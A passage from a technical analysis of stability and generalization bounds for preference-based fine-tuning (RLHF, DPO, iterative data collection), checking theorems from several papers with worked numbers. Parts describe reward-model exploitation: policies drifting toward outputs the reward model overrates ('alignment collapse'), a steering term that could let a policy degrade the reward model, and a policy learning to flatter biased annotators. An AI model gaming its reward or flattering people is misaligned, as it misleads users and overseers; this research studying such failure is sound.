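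Suppose the developer picks the β that minimises the sum of the two caps. With ζ = 0.002, as for the linear model at n = 10,000, the best β is 0.0085 and the sum is 0.235. With a hundred times more data and the same λ, ζ falls to 0.00002, the best β to 0.00085, and the sum to 0.0235. The sum therefore falls as 1/√n even though ζ falls as 1/n. If ζ itself fell only as 1/√n, the sum would fall as n^(−1/4). So the developer can get the 1/n rate for the gap only by never weakening the penalty as the data grows, which puts a fixed limit on how well the policy can do.

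### Theorems 17 and 18 and Corollary 14

Horwitz and colleagues prove a version of the product bound for risk-adjusted preferences. They assume a finite set Y of possible responses and a cap ζ on the change in any risk-adjusted win probability between neighbouring datasets. For each dataset they take the exact equilibrium policy. Their Theorem 17 states that the policies from two neighbouring datasets satisfy

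KL(π_S‖π_S′) ≤ ζ²/μ²,

where μ is the modulus from Theorem 5. The proof relies on that theorem and inherits the gap in its proof. Without risk adjustment μ equals β, and the direct argument for the equilibrium gives the same bound by a sound route.

Theorem 18 turns this into a bound on the generalization gap. Its loss takes two responses y and y′ and an opponent y″, and squares the difference between two numbers. One is how far the policy has shifted the log-odds between y and y′ away from the reference. The other is the shift that the preferences call for, which is (1/β) times the difference between the probabilities that y and y′ beat y″. The theorem assumes that this loss never exceeds some B and changes by at most L per unit of total variation, for every policy that training could produce. It also needs one positive lower bound on μ that holds for every possible dataset. The expected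 gap is then at most

γₙ = L·√|Y|·ζ/(√2·μ).

So their K is √|Y|/(√2·μ). The √2 comes from Pinsker's inequality and the √|Y| from the Euclidean length in Theorem 5.

The expected gap is of the same order as ζ, whether that is 1/n or 1/√n. For the gap on a single sample, Corollary 14 puts γₙ into the high-probability bound of Bousquet and colleagues, which adds logarithmic factors and a sampling term of order B/√n. When ζ is of order 1/√n, the whole bound shrinks at that rate up to logarithms. The sampling term stays at order 1/√n however stable the preference model is, so the main text's claim that the rate "sharpens" to 1/n when ζ is of order 1/n holds for the expected gap but not for Corollary 14.

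Li and colleagues also arrive at 1/√n, up to logarithms, but their bound contains no ζ because they take the reward as given.

### The size of the constants

A bound with the right rate can still be too large to use. In Theorem 18 most of the size comes from L, for which Horwitz and colleagues give the formula

L = 8D/p_min.

Here p_min is the smallest probability that any trained policy gives to any response, and D is an upper bound on the quantity being squared. If the win probabilities are at most M in size and the reference policy is uniform, then p_min = e^(−2M/β)/|Y| and D = 4·log(1/p_min) + 2M/β.

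With ten responses, M = 1 and β = 1, p_min is 0.0135 and D is 19.2, so L is about 11,400. Multiplying by √10/√2 gives

γₙ ≈ 25,000·ζ.

(The lemma behind L states D with a 2 instead of the 4, which would give about 14,000, but its proof and the later remarks use the 4.) With the linear model's ζ of 0.002, the bound is about 50. In this example, the loss at equilibrium cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative.

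The division by p_min loosens the bound the most. It arises because the loss contains logarithms of probabilities, and a logarithm is very steep near zero. Halving a response's probability from 0.0135 moves the policy by only 0.007 in total variation but lowers the response's log-probability by 0.69. The problem is far worse for a language model, since p_min cannot exceed 1/|Y|, which is about 10^(−470) for the 100-token responses considered earlier.

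The equilibrium policy cannot make such moves freely, because win probabilities determine its log-ratios, and these probabilities change by at most ζ for a given opponent. Measuring the policy's movement in total variation discards this information, so the bound has to allow for the worst case on rare responses.

### Bounding the log-ratios directly

The following derivation, which is not from the preprint, uses the equilibrium equation to bound the log-ratios themselves. It covers preferences without risk adjustment and holds the loss's target fixed, so the win probabilities in the loss do not change when the preference model is refitted. Let π and π′ be the equilibria for P and P′, whose entries differ by at most ζ. Let u be the log-ratio in the loss, log[π(y)π_ref(y′)/(π(y′)π_ref(y))].

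1. The equilibrium equation gives u = ((Pπ)_y − (Pπ)_y′)/β. Both win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so u is at most 1/β in size. The target is also at most 1/β in size, so the number inside the square is at most 2/β.
2. Replacing P by P′ changes each response's average win probability against a fixed opponent by at most ζ. The difference between two such probabilities changes by at most 2ζ.
3. The opponent changes as well, because the opponent is the policy itself. It moves by at most ζ/(2β) in total variation. Each average win probability changes by at most the same amount, and the difference between two of them by at most ζ/β.
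4. Adding these and dividing by β, the log-ratio u changes by at most (2ζ/β)(1 + 1/(2β)).
5. The loss is a square, and a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). By step 1 the sum is at most 4/β, and by step 4 the difference is at most (2ζ/β)(1 + 1/(2β)).

Multiplying the two gives

γₙ ≤ (8ζ/β²)(1 + 1/(2β)).

At β = 1 this is 12ζ, about 2,000 times smaller than the bound from Theorem 18. It contains neither p_min nor |Y|, and it holds for any reference policy that gives every response some probability. The next table compares the two multipliers of ζ for ten responses and a uniform reference.

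| β | Theorem 18 | Direct derivation | Largest possible loss (4/β²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,000 | 12 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 570,000 | 64 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 × 10¹³ | 4,800 | 400 |

Part of the growth in the third column comes from the loss itself getting larger as β falls. The direct bound as a share of the largest possible loss is ζ(2 + 1/β), which is 3ζ at β = 1 and 12ζ at β = 0.1. With ζ = 0.002, these shares are 0.6% and 2.4%.

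The direct bound is still loose in easy cases. In the ten-annotator example with an evenly split target and β = 1, changing one vote moves the log-ratio from 0.1 to 0 and the loss from 0.01 to 0, while the bound with ζ = 0.1 allows the loss to change by 1.2. The bound is this large because it must also cover preferences near 0 and 1 and targets that differ greatly from the policy, which don't occur in this example.

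Horwitz and colleagues argue that a developer could not tune β to reach the 1/n regime without exponentially increasing the constant e^(2M/β). But raising β, which adds stability, makes this constant smaller, and it grows only when a developer lowers β. In the case without risk adjustment, the exponential is also an artifact of the proof, since the direct bound grows only as 1/β³ when β is small.

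The difference matters for a developer who weakens the penalty as the data grows. With M = 1 and β = 2/ln n, which is 0.22 at n = 10,000, the factor e^(2M/β) is exactly n, which cancels the whole benefit of a preference model with ζ of order 1/n. The same schedule loosens the direct bound by only a few powers of ln n.

### Distance to the population equilibrium

Theorem 7 of Horwitz and colleagues also has a 1/n rate, but it bounds something else. Let π* be the equilibrium under the population's true preferences and π̂ the equilibrium under preferences estimated from n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem states,

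KL(π*‖π̂) ≤ constant × M_R²·log(|Y|/δ)/(μ²n).

M_R is the largest factor by which the risk measure can raise the weight of an opponent, so it is 1 for the plain average and 4 for an average over the worst quarter. The joined bound limits the distance between the trained policy and the ideal policy π*. A preference model that always predicts 1/2 has a generalization gap of zero, but its policy never gets closer to π*.

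The two results also use different units. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of order 1/n corresponds to a total variation distance of order 1/√n. Suppose 10,000 people from an evenly split population vote on one pair. At β = 1, the policy is within 0.0025 of the population equilibrium with 95% probability, and the KL divergence is then at most about 0.000012. Replacing one vote moves the policy by at most 0.000025. Quadrupling the number of votes halves the distance and reduces both the divergence and the effect of one vote to a quarter.

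Theorem 7 has a 1/n rate because the stability lemma bounds the KL divergence by the square of the error in the estimated win probabilities, which is of order 1/√n. This ordinary error is enough to give the faster rate once squared, although the authors credit Bernstein's inequality, a concentration result that accounts for variance.

The constant hides a factor of |Y|³, where |Y| is the number of possible responses. The proof estimates each pair's win probability from that pair's own comparisons, so it needs every pair to appear often enough. With ten responses the factor is 1,000. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is vacuous.

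In the special case for entropic risk, the proof's estimator has a further error that remains however many votes there are. Entropic risk with parameter λ replaces a response's average win probability with −(1/λ) times the log of the average of exp(−λ × win probability). The estimator applies the exponential to single votes, each 0 or 1, instead of to the estimated win probability. Suppose one response beats a certain opponent with probability 0.6 and another beats it with probability 0.4. Against that opponent alone, their risk-adjusted values differ by 0.2, but the estimated difference converges to 0.185 at λ = 1 and to 0.041 at λ = 10. Estimating each win probability before applying the exponential would remove this error.

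Theorem 7 extends a result that Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) proved without risk adjustment in *Beyond Pessimism*. They fit the preferences by least squares within a finite class of functions that contains the true one, then solve the game for the fitted preferences. They measure success by the duality gap, the total the two players could gain by switching to their best replies under the true preferences. They prove that this gap falls as 1/n up to logarithms, which improves on the 1/√n rate in earlier work.

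The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires the data to cover only the pairs that arise when one player follows the equilibrium and the other plays anything. This is a weaker requirement than Theorem 7's, but still demanding, because the other player may give responses that no sensible policy would. Zhang and colleagues also measure changes in logits by the largest change in any single logit instead of by Euclidean length, which avoids the factor √|Y|.

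Horwitz and colleagues compare the earlier rate, which they report as 1/(βn), with their own 1/(β²n), and leave the factor of β between them as an open question. At least part of the difference comes from using different units. Zhang and colleagues show that the value a player loses by departing from a best reply is β times a KL divergence, so a divergence of order 1/(β²n) corresponds to a loss in value of order 1/(βn).

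### Objections to the premises

The exchange argument assumes independent comparisons, but real comparisons share prompts, rankings and annotators. A developer can restore independence by choosing a larger unit, but this increases ζ. In the earlier example with 40 annotators, counting each annotator's comparisons as one record raises the bound on γₙ at β = 1 from 0.001 to 0.25.

Requiring ζ to hold for every dataset is a strong condition, and nobody has shown that deep preference models satisfy it at a useful rate. For the expected gap, on-average stability is enough, because the bound on the policy's movement holds for each pair of datasets separately, with the actual change in the preference model in place of ζ. The expected gap is therefore at most L·K times the average change in predictions on a fresh comparison's prompt when that comparison replaces a random one in the dataset. A developer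 could estimate this average by retraining the preference model. The high-probability bound still needs ζ to hold for every dataset, because Corollary 14 assumes a uniform cap.

Theorem 18 similarly requires μ to stay positive for every dataset. This always holds without risk adjustment, and Horwitz and colleagues prove that the estimated preferences satisfy the condition under risk adjustment with high probability once the least-compared pair has enough comparisons. For entropic risk with ten responses, λ = 1, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their threshold is more than 600 million comparisons of that pair. They describe it as conservative and suggest checking the condition on the fitted preferences instead, which is practical for a small set of responses.

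Exact optimisation is the premise that real training most clearly violates. The resulting error in the policy can be as large as √(g/(2β)), where g is the shortfall in the penalised objective, so a 1/n rate for γₙ would require g to fall as 1/n².

Zhang and colleagues partly answer this by replacing the exact solution with self-play, in which the policy repeatedly updates against itself. They show that after T rounds the last policy keeps the 1/n guarantee, plus an optimisation error of order 1/√T. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) reaches the same two rates, up to logarithmic factors, for games with several steps.

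Both results concern closeness to the true equilibrium, for which T of order n² is enough. Using them to bound stability takes many more rounds, because a duality gap of 1/√T allows a total variation error of order T^(−1/4). A 1/n rate for γₙ would therefore need T of order n⁴, or 10¹⁶ rounds at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual runs on neighbouring datasets may end up much closer together.

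A developer may also use the sample to choose β. Suppose they train with β = 1 and β = 0.1 and keep whichever policy does better on it. One changed vote can reverse the choice. In the ten-annotator example with scores, that would move the probability of A between 0.6 and 0.983, and the jump would not shrink with more data if the two candidates were nearly tied. Dividing δ among the candidates, as before, removes the need for the choice to be stable, and with Corollary 14 the bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

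Training software also departs from the exact penalty. Tang and colleagues note that how developers estimate the penalty can affect the stability of the optimisation. Clipping the log-ratios also changes K. For example, if one of two responses is very rare under the reference, its penalty per unit of probability stops rising once its log-ratio reaches the clipping limit. The policy can then move by up to about 1/β per unit of score difference instead of 1/(4β), so in this example clipping makes the constant four times larger but doesn't change the rate.

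The last premise is that refitting the preference model does not change the loss function. The target in Theorem 18 consists of win probabilities, which the proof holds fixed while the policy changes. If they come from the fitted preference model, refitting changes them too, by up to 2ζ/β in total. Adding this to step 4 of the direct derivation raises the bound to (8ζ/β²)(2 + 1/(2β)), or 20ζ at β = 1, but does not change the rate.

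But with a refitted target, the gap measures little. At equilibrium, the policy's log-ratios equal the shifts that the fitted preferences call for, averaged over opponents drawn from the policy itself. If the loss averages over those opponents before squaring, as the training objective of Horwitz and colleagues does, the loss is zero for every pair of responses, old or new, so the gap is zero for any preference model, including one that has memorised its labels. If the loss uses one sampled opponent at a time, it measures only how much the win probabilities vary between opponents.

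The loss does not contain an annotator's label in either version. It measures whether the policy agrees with a preference model on sampled responses, and a policy can agree perfectly with a preference model that is wrong about people's preferences. Fixing the target at the population's true win probabilities would make the loss measure agreement with those preferences, but no developer can compute that loss.

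A different loss avoids the problem. Take a comparison with a fresh human label, and let the loss be the policy's probability of the rejected response divided by its total probability for the two responses. This loss is σ of a log-ratio, and σ never has a slope above 1/4, so step 4 gives

γₙ ≤ (ζ/(2β))(1 + 1/(2β)).

The bound is 0.75ζ at β = 1 and 30ζ at β = 0.1. For the linear preference model with 10,000 comparisons and ζ = 0.002, the expected gap between the policy's agreement with the labels in its sample and its agreement with new labels is at most 0.0015 at β = 1 and 0.06 at β = 0.1. The bound does not require a minimum probability or depend on the number of possible responses, but it still assumes the exact equilibrium and a proven value of ζ.

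## Other set-ups: replaced prompts, direct preference optimisation, repeated data collection

So far, we have assumed that a developer collects comparisons once, fits a preference model to them, and optimises a policy exactly against that model. Real pipelines often differ. Policy optimisation uses its own finite sample of prompts, some methods have no separate preference model, and many developers collect new comparisons after training has begun.

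### A replaced prompt

Li and colleagues assume the true reward is known, so their data contains prompts but no comparisons. They study how much the trained policy changes when one of the n prompts is replaced.

Their reward for a response y to a prompt x is the linear function θ*·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed feature vector of length at most B and θ* is a weight vector of length at most D. The policies have the matching form π_θ ∝ π_ref·exp(θ·φ), with β set to 1 by rescaling the reward, and training searches for θ within a ball of radius R = 3D. In place of a loss, they use the penalised objective for a single prompt, f_θ(x), which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. Stability is the most that f_θ(x) can change at any prompt x.

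The policy class contains the exact solution, so the same weights θ* maximise the objective on every prompt, and therefore on any sample of prompts, even after one is replaced. But other weights may also maximise it on a given sample. If the responses to the training prompts never differ along some direction of feature space, the training objective is flat in that direction. Training then does not determine θ along that direction, which may matter on a new prompt.

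The feature-coverage assumption limits this problem. Let V_S(θ) be the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses, averaged over the training prompts. Its column space consists of the directions in which these features vary. Li and colleagues assume that the feature vector of any prompt and response lies within distance εₙ of this space, where εₙ is of order 1/n.

The gradient of the training objective is V_S(θ)(θ* − θ), and this formula links small gradients to stability.

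1. In the covered directions, a small gradient means that θ is close to θ*. The distance is at most the gradient's length divided by the smallest positive eigenvalue of V_S(θ).
2. In the other directions θ may be far from θ*, but feature vectors extend at most εₙ that way, so the effect on any score is small.
3. Replacing one prompt changes the gradient at a given θ by at most 4RB²/n. Weights with zero gradient on the new sample therefore have a gradient of at most that length on the old one.
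4. The optima for the two samples therefore give every response nearly the same score. If X, of order 1/n, bounds the difference, the objective changes by at most X + 2RB√X.

Pinsker's inequality introduces the square root, which slows the rate from 1/n to n^(−1/2) and halves the exponents for gradient ascent. After T steps, the smallest gradient reached is of order T^(−1/2) for ordinary gradient ascent and of order T^(−1/4), up to logarithms, for stochastic gradient ascent, which uses one random prompt per step.

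| Method | Stability bound of Li and colleagues | Bound without the square root |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | n^(−1/2) | n^(−2) |
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | T^(−1) + n^(−2) |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) + n^(−2) |

The argument for the last column is not in the paper. For each prompt, the objective at θ is below its maximum by exactly KL(π_θ‖π_θ*), by the identity behind the exact solution. At an exact optimum, each score has an error of at most 4Dεₙ, so score differences have an error of at most 8Dεₙ. The earlier bound of s²/8 on the divergence then gives a shortfall of at most 8D²εₙ² on every prompt. The shortfalls for both samples lie between zero and this bound, so replacing a prompt changes the objective by at most 8D²εₙ².

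The gap on a single sample still shrinks only as n^(−1/2), because an average over n prompts has sampling error of that order. This error affects the developer's estimate of the policy's performance but doesn't make the policy worse.

Everything here depends on the coverage assumption, which Li and colleagues state for every training set. It can't hold for every set in any interesting case, because a set made of n copies of one prompt covers only what that prompt covers, and its remainder is the same for n = 10 and n = 10 million. At best, the assumption holds for typical samples.

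Suppose one training prompt has two responses whose features are +1 and −1 along a direction that no other training prompt uses. The true weight is 1, and the reference policy gives each response probability 1/2. With this prompt in the sample, the policy learns to give the better response a probability of 0.88. If another prompt replaces it, gradient ascent from the reference policy leaves the probability at 0.5, and the objective on the original prompt is 0.43 lower. This drop does not depend on n, as with the pair of responses that annotators compared only once.

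The average effect is much smaller. If such prompts make up a share p of the population, the probability that a new prompt is of this kind and the sample of n contains none is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most about 0.37/n. The expected loss is then at most 0.16/n.

Li and colleagues prove that if the prompts cover every direction on average, a large enough sample makes θ* the only optimum. Their threshold is very conservative. With 20 equally likely directions, unit-length features and weights of length at most 1, it requires more than 80 million prompts for 95% certainty. Directly calculating the chance of missing a direction shows that 117 prompts are enough.

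They also ran simulations on synthetic problems with 24 and 32 relevant dimensions, inside feature spaces of 32 and 38 dimensions. They trained on 7 to 22 prompts, using 50n² steps of gradient ascent or 10n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent, and measured the shortfall on 15,000 new prompts. They report that the shortfall decreased in line with n^(−1/2).

This is weak evidence for the rate. Over that range n^(−1/2) falls only from 0.38 to 0.21, and many other curves would look similar. There were always fewer prompts than relevant dimensions, so they never covered every direction. The simulations also measured the shortfall and did not compare policies trained on neighbouring samples.

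### Why more steps help in this case

The non-convex bound of Hardt and colleagues gets worse with more steps, because each step can push two runs further apart. Li and colleagues get the opposite result. They prove that every point with zero gradient is a global maximum in their problem, and θ* is a maximum for both samples. More steps therefore bring two runs on neighbouring samples closer to θ* in the directions that both samples cover. In a further simulation with 14 relevant dimensions and 7 or 10 prompts, the shortfall shrank with more steps.

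The two runs can move apart before they get closer, even while the bound falls. They start from the same weights, so the distance between them is initially zero. Suppose ten training prompts share a direction and the replacement removes one of them. If the curvature stays constant, the first run has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−10u) of the way to the true weight and the second 1 − e^(−9u), where u is proportional to the number of steps divided by n. The difference between these fractions rises from zero to about 0.04 and then returns to zero, so a developer who stops early could stop near the peak.

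The rates also omit the dependence on the eigenvalues of V_S. A direction that only one prompt uses has an eigenvalue of order 1/n, so gradient ascent needs on the order of n steps to learn it. According to the theorem, stochastic gradient ascent needs n⁴ steps to match the n^(−1/2) term, or 10¹⁶ steps for 10,000 prompts. The theorem covers the iterate with the smallest full gradient, but developers normally keep the last one.

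The benefit of longer training depends on both runs having the same target. Replacing a comparison changes the fitted reward and therefore the target, so if both runs train to convergence, their policies differ by as much as the targets do. The targets also differ if the policy class can't represent the best policy, because training then converges to a compromise between prompts that depends on which prompts are in the sample.

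### When both samples are finite

In the full pipeline, the developer fits a preference model to n comparisons and then optimises the policy on m prompts. The argument about prompts holds for any reward whose penalised optimum is in the policy class, so it covers a fitted linear reward as well as the true reward.

Let γ_c be the largest change in the loss when the developer replaces one comparison and keeps the prompts, and γ_p the largest change when they replace one prompt and keep the comparisons. Take a loss that depends on one comparison and one prompt, such as the probability of the rejected response plus the penalty on the prompt, and average it over all nm combinations. To compare this average with new data, the exchange argument has to swap in a fresh comparison and then a fresh prompt. The first swap costs at most γ_c and the second at most γ_p, so

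expected gap ≤ γ_c + γ_p.

For the penalised linear preference model with scores, 10,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, the comparison term is at most 0.02. If the prompt term is 1/√m, 2,500 prompts reduce it to 0.02 and a million reduce it to 0.001. Prompts need no annotator, so a developer can usually make the prompt term small, leaving the comparison term as the larger part of the sum. If the same prompts are used in both steps, replacing one record changes both samples, and the stability to that record is again at most the sum of the two terms. For a single dataset, the high-probability bounds also add sampling errors of order 1/√n and 1/√m.

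### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, it minimises

−log σ(β·log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π_ref(l)]).

The implicit score of y is β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and the DPO loss is the Bradley-Terry loss of these scores. If the policy class is unrestricted, it contains the solution of the penalised problem for every set of scores r, and the implicit score of that solution is r, up to a constant for each prompt. Minimising the DPO loss over policies therefore gives the same policy as fitting r and then solving the penalised problem.

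The ten-annotator example therefore gives the same result as before. β does not change the fitted scores, so a single comparison still affects the policy through the factor 1/β.

Because of this equivalence, DPO also has the weakness of an unpenalised fit. If a pair has only one comparison, flipping its label moves the policy from one extreme to the other, whatever the value of β. In the two-step pipeline, a developer can constrain the scores before optimising the policy, but in DPO any constraint acts on the policy's weights.

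In direct preference optimisation, the effect of β on stability depends on which weights the developer penalises. For policies of the form π_θ ∝ π_ref·exp(θ·φ), the implicit scores are linear with weights βθ. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of βθ gives the penalised linear model from before, and one comparison moves the policy by at most 2B²/(βλn). Weight decay towards the reference model instead penalises θ. A penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of θ equals λ/(2β²) times the squared length of βθ, so the bound becomes 2B²β/(λn).

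With B = 1, λ = 0.1 and n = 10,000, both bounds are 0.002 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.02 with the penalty on scores and 0.0002 with the penalty on policy weights. The policy is more stable in the second case because the same weight decay penalises the implicit scores a hundred times more strongly, so the policy learns less from the comparisons.

Early stopping works in a similar way. In *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, Im and Li (2024) analyse a language model in which only the last layer is trained and each response is one token. They track the reward margin (the winner's implicit score minus the loser's) during continuous gradient descent. Each training comparison changes another comparison's margin at a rate proportional to β², the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings, and a factor for shared responses. That factor is 2 if the winner and loser are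 the same, −2 if they are reversed, and 0 if the two comparisons share no response.

The loss is convex in this setting, so the argument for gradient descent on convex losses gives a stability bound, which Im and Li do not state. For embeddings of length 1, each comparison's gradient has length at most β√2, so weights trained for time t on neighbouring datasets are at most 2√2·βt/n apart. The two policies' log-odds between any two tokens then differ by at most 4βt/n, and the policies differ by at most βt/n in total variation.

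For a given training time, a smaller β therefore gives a more stable policy. But the margins grow in proportion to β²t, so fitting the comparisons equally well takes a time proportional to 1/β². Substituting that time gives a bound proportional to 1/(βn), and the usual dependence on β is back. (With longer responses the loss is no longer convex, because each response changes the context for its own later tokens, so this bound doesn't apply.)

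### Guarantees for DPO

Im and Li prove a guarantee for data that falls into clusters. The data covers K concepts, such as a personality trait or a political view, each with one cluster of prompts that fit it and one of prompts that don't. Within a cluster, every comparison has the same winner and loser, and the embeddings are spread around a centre with Gaussian noise. They show that, given Q training comparisons from each cluster, every training margin becomes positive with high probability after a limited amount of training. The model then also ranks new comparisons from the same clusters correctly with high probability.

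Their theorem shows that the margins are between 0.027 and 1.1 at the stopping time, so the model is still far from fitting its labels. The bound above then implies that one comparison can move the policy by at most about 0.11/(βQ). This limit depends on Q, the number of similar comparisons, and not on the total number.

The guarantee is mostly of qualitative interest. With ten concepts, the stated probability of success is positive only when Q exceeds about 160,000, which means more than three million comparisons. The noise in each coordinate must also be below 1/(4√Q), so the clusters must be tighter in larger datasets. The guarantee also assumes that no two annotators disagree about the same kind of prompt. A positive margin means only that training has raised the winner's odds against the loser. If those odds rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 90, the comparison counts as correct under the theorem,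 although the policy still strongly favours the loser. Im and Li report that experiments on language models support the predicted behaviour of the margins.

Restricting the policy class further can break the equivalence with the two-step pipeline. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which the class cannot represent the true reward as implicit scores. Even with unlimited comparisons, the result depends on how often annotators compared each pair. DPO moves the policy in the right direction if they compared the first two responses with each other far more often than the other pairs, but other proportions move it the wrong way or not at all.

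A two-step pipeline with a flexible reward model could recover the true scores in this example and then search for the best policy in the restricted class. DPO instead fits its implicit scores as closely as possible to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Replacing a comparison can therefore change a DPO policy by changing how often a pair appears, even if the new label agrees with the true reward. Replacing one record in a large dataset changes these proportions by only 1/n, so this effect need not make DPO unstable. But changing how prompts or pairs are sampled can change the policy a lot.

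Several other results bound DPO's accuracy. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) assumes that the true reward lies in the model class. Its bound on the shortfall contains a statistical term of order 1/(βn) and a regularisation term proportional to β. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) bounds the average squared error in the estimated reward differences for a variant of DPO. This bound falls as 1/n but is proportional to the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 prompts with ten responses each, that factor is 100,000.

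Neither bound implies uniform stability, for the same reasons that a preference model's average accuracy does not cap ζ.

Horwitz and colleagues' replace-one theorem uses the squared loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. But the theorem assumes a separately fitted preference model, so it does not cover a policy fitted directly to labels.

The squared loss helps when a pair has a single comparison, because it gives the log-odds a finite target of 1/(2β) in the winner's favour. With an unrestricted class and an even reference, flipping the label moves the policy by 0.24 at β = 1 and by 0.99 at β = 0.1, compared with 1 in both cases under DPO.

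### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

Many developers repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, ask annotators to compare them, refit the preference model and optimise the policy. A comparison from the first round influences the policy trained in that round, and that policy generates the responses annotators compare in the second round.

The exchange argument fails for first-round comparisons in this set-up because the later data depend on the training record but not on the fresh record.

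The stability argument still applies to the last round if the earlier rounds are held fixed, because the newest comparisons are then independent draws from one distribution. Stability to replacing one of them bounds the expected generalization gap on new comparisons from that distribution. But those comparisons contain responses from the previous policy, while users receive responses from the new one. If each comparison has one response from the policy and the loss lies between 0 and 1, switching to the new policy's responses increases the expected loss by at most the total variation distance between the two policies.

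To see how far the effect of one early comparison can spread, suppose each round has n comparisons, each between a response from the current policy and one from a fixed reference policy, and the developer refits the preference model on only the newest round.

1. Replacing one first-round comparison moves the first policy by at most Kζ in total variation.
2. Run the original and the altered pipeline with matched random draws. Each response from the first policy then differs between the two with probability at most Kζ, so on average at most nKζ of the second-round comparisons differ.
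3. Each of these moves the second preference model by at most ζ, so the second policy moves by at most nKζ times as much as the first did.

Each further round multiplies the bound by nKζ. For the penalised linear model in the preference game, this factor is B²/(βλ), which does not depend on n. It equals 10 when B = 1, λ = 0.1 and β = 1. The bound shows that the influence of an early comparison fades only if the factor is below 1, which requires β above 10 for the same B and λ. If ζ is of order 1/√n, the factor grows as √n, so larger rounds make the bound worse.

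If the developer refits on all the comparisons collected so far, the altered records stay in the data, but each one has less weight. The table gives the resulting bounds for n = 10,000 on how far the policy moves, averaged over the random draws.

| Round | Refit on newest round only | Refit on all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0055 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.072 |

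These are worst cases, in which every altered comparison pushes the preference model in the same direction. In practice many of the changes would cancel. Still, stability in each round does not guarantee stability over several rounds. It also matters that one response in each comparison comes from the fixed reference policy. If both came from the current policy, a good response that the first policy rarely produced could disappear from later data, and annotators would have no chance to correct the mistake.

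### Alignment collapse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this feedback as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by refitting to the policy's outputs. They use influence functions, which measure how the fitted parameters change when one record gets slightly more weight. The influence of a record is −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of its loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss.

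This is a small-change version of replacing one record. In the penalised linear model, the gradient has length at most 2B and every eigenvalue of H is at least λ, so an influence has length at most 2B/λ. Replacing one of the n records therefore moves the weights by at most about 4B/(λn), the same size as the exact bound on the fitting step.

Gauthier and colleagues show that the full gradient of the policy's objective has two parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other, which they call parameter steering, accounts for how the policy's outputs will change the reward model at the next refit. Standard iterative training leaves out parameter steering, and the policy then moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining on those outputs reinforces the errors, a process the paper calls alignment collapse.

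Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds a correction to the reward. In its simplified form for single responses, the correction is

−(r − U)·‖∇r‖²,

where r is the learned reward, U the true utility and ∇r the gradient of r with respect to the reward model's weights. It lowers the reward of responses that the model overrates, most of all where a single record would move the model's score a long way.

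The simplification matters because the exact steering term favours outputs that will raise the reward model's future scores, and a policy could in principle raise them by making the model less accurate. The simplified form measures only how training on a response changes that response's own score. An accurate label lowers the score of an overrated response, so the simplified form penalises that response.

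In a test with a known utility function and a small neural reward model, standard training first approached the best policy and then drifted away, while the corrected version reached it. The reward model trained on a buffer of 50 records, and each iteration added five new ones, so a record left after ten iterations but could still affect later data through the policy. Collapse was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true utility, and a larger model substantially improved standard training.

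The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight candidate responses and was trained on the highest-scoring one. Another language model stood in for the annotators. A third model compared the resulting policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
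|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the simulated annotator's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Correction estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 |

A developer does not know the true preferences, so could use only the version in the second row. Its advantage is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (about 0.057 two-sided). The test accounts for random variation between questions but not between training runs. Variation between runs could be large in a pipeline that selects the top-scoring candidate and feeds the result back into its own data.

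Gauthier and colleagues derive the steering term for a strongly convex reward-model loss, but note that large neural reward models do not satisfy this condition globally. In the language-model experiment they trained only the reward model's last layer, which is closer to the linear case. The correction also does not guarantee stability, because among responses to which the reward model is sensitive, it discourages the policy from using only the overrated ones. It adds a bonus for the underrated ones, and new comparisons of those can also change the reward model substantially.

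## What a small generalization gap does not guarantee

A learner can have a small generalization gap and still have high losses on both the sample and new data, as in the earlier example of the learner that ignores its data. A procedure that learns a lot from its data can also have high losses on both, for reasons unrelated to how much one comparison changes what it learns.

### Biased labels and misspecified models

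Suppose 10,000 people compare a short answer with a long one. They would split evenly if they had time to read both, but they are in a hurry, and 70% pick the long one. A preference model that predicts the observed frequency gives the long answer a 0.7 probability of being preferred, and replacing one label changes this by 0.0001. In the preference game with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, the trained policy gives the long answer with probability 0.88, and replacing one label changes that by at most 0.0005.

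The policy's loss, the probability it gives to the rejected response, is about 0.35 both on the sample and on new comparisons from hurried annotators. On comparisons labelled by careful annotators, it would be 0.5. The generalization gap leaves out this difference of 0.15 because the new comparisons have the same bias as the sample. Similarly, if annotators favoured answers that agree with them, the policy could learn to flatter without widening the gap. More labels would only make the preference model reproduce the bias more reliably.

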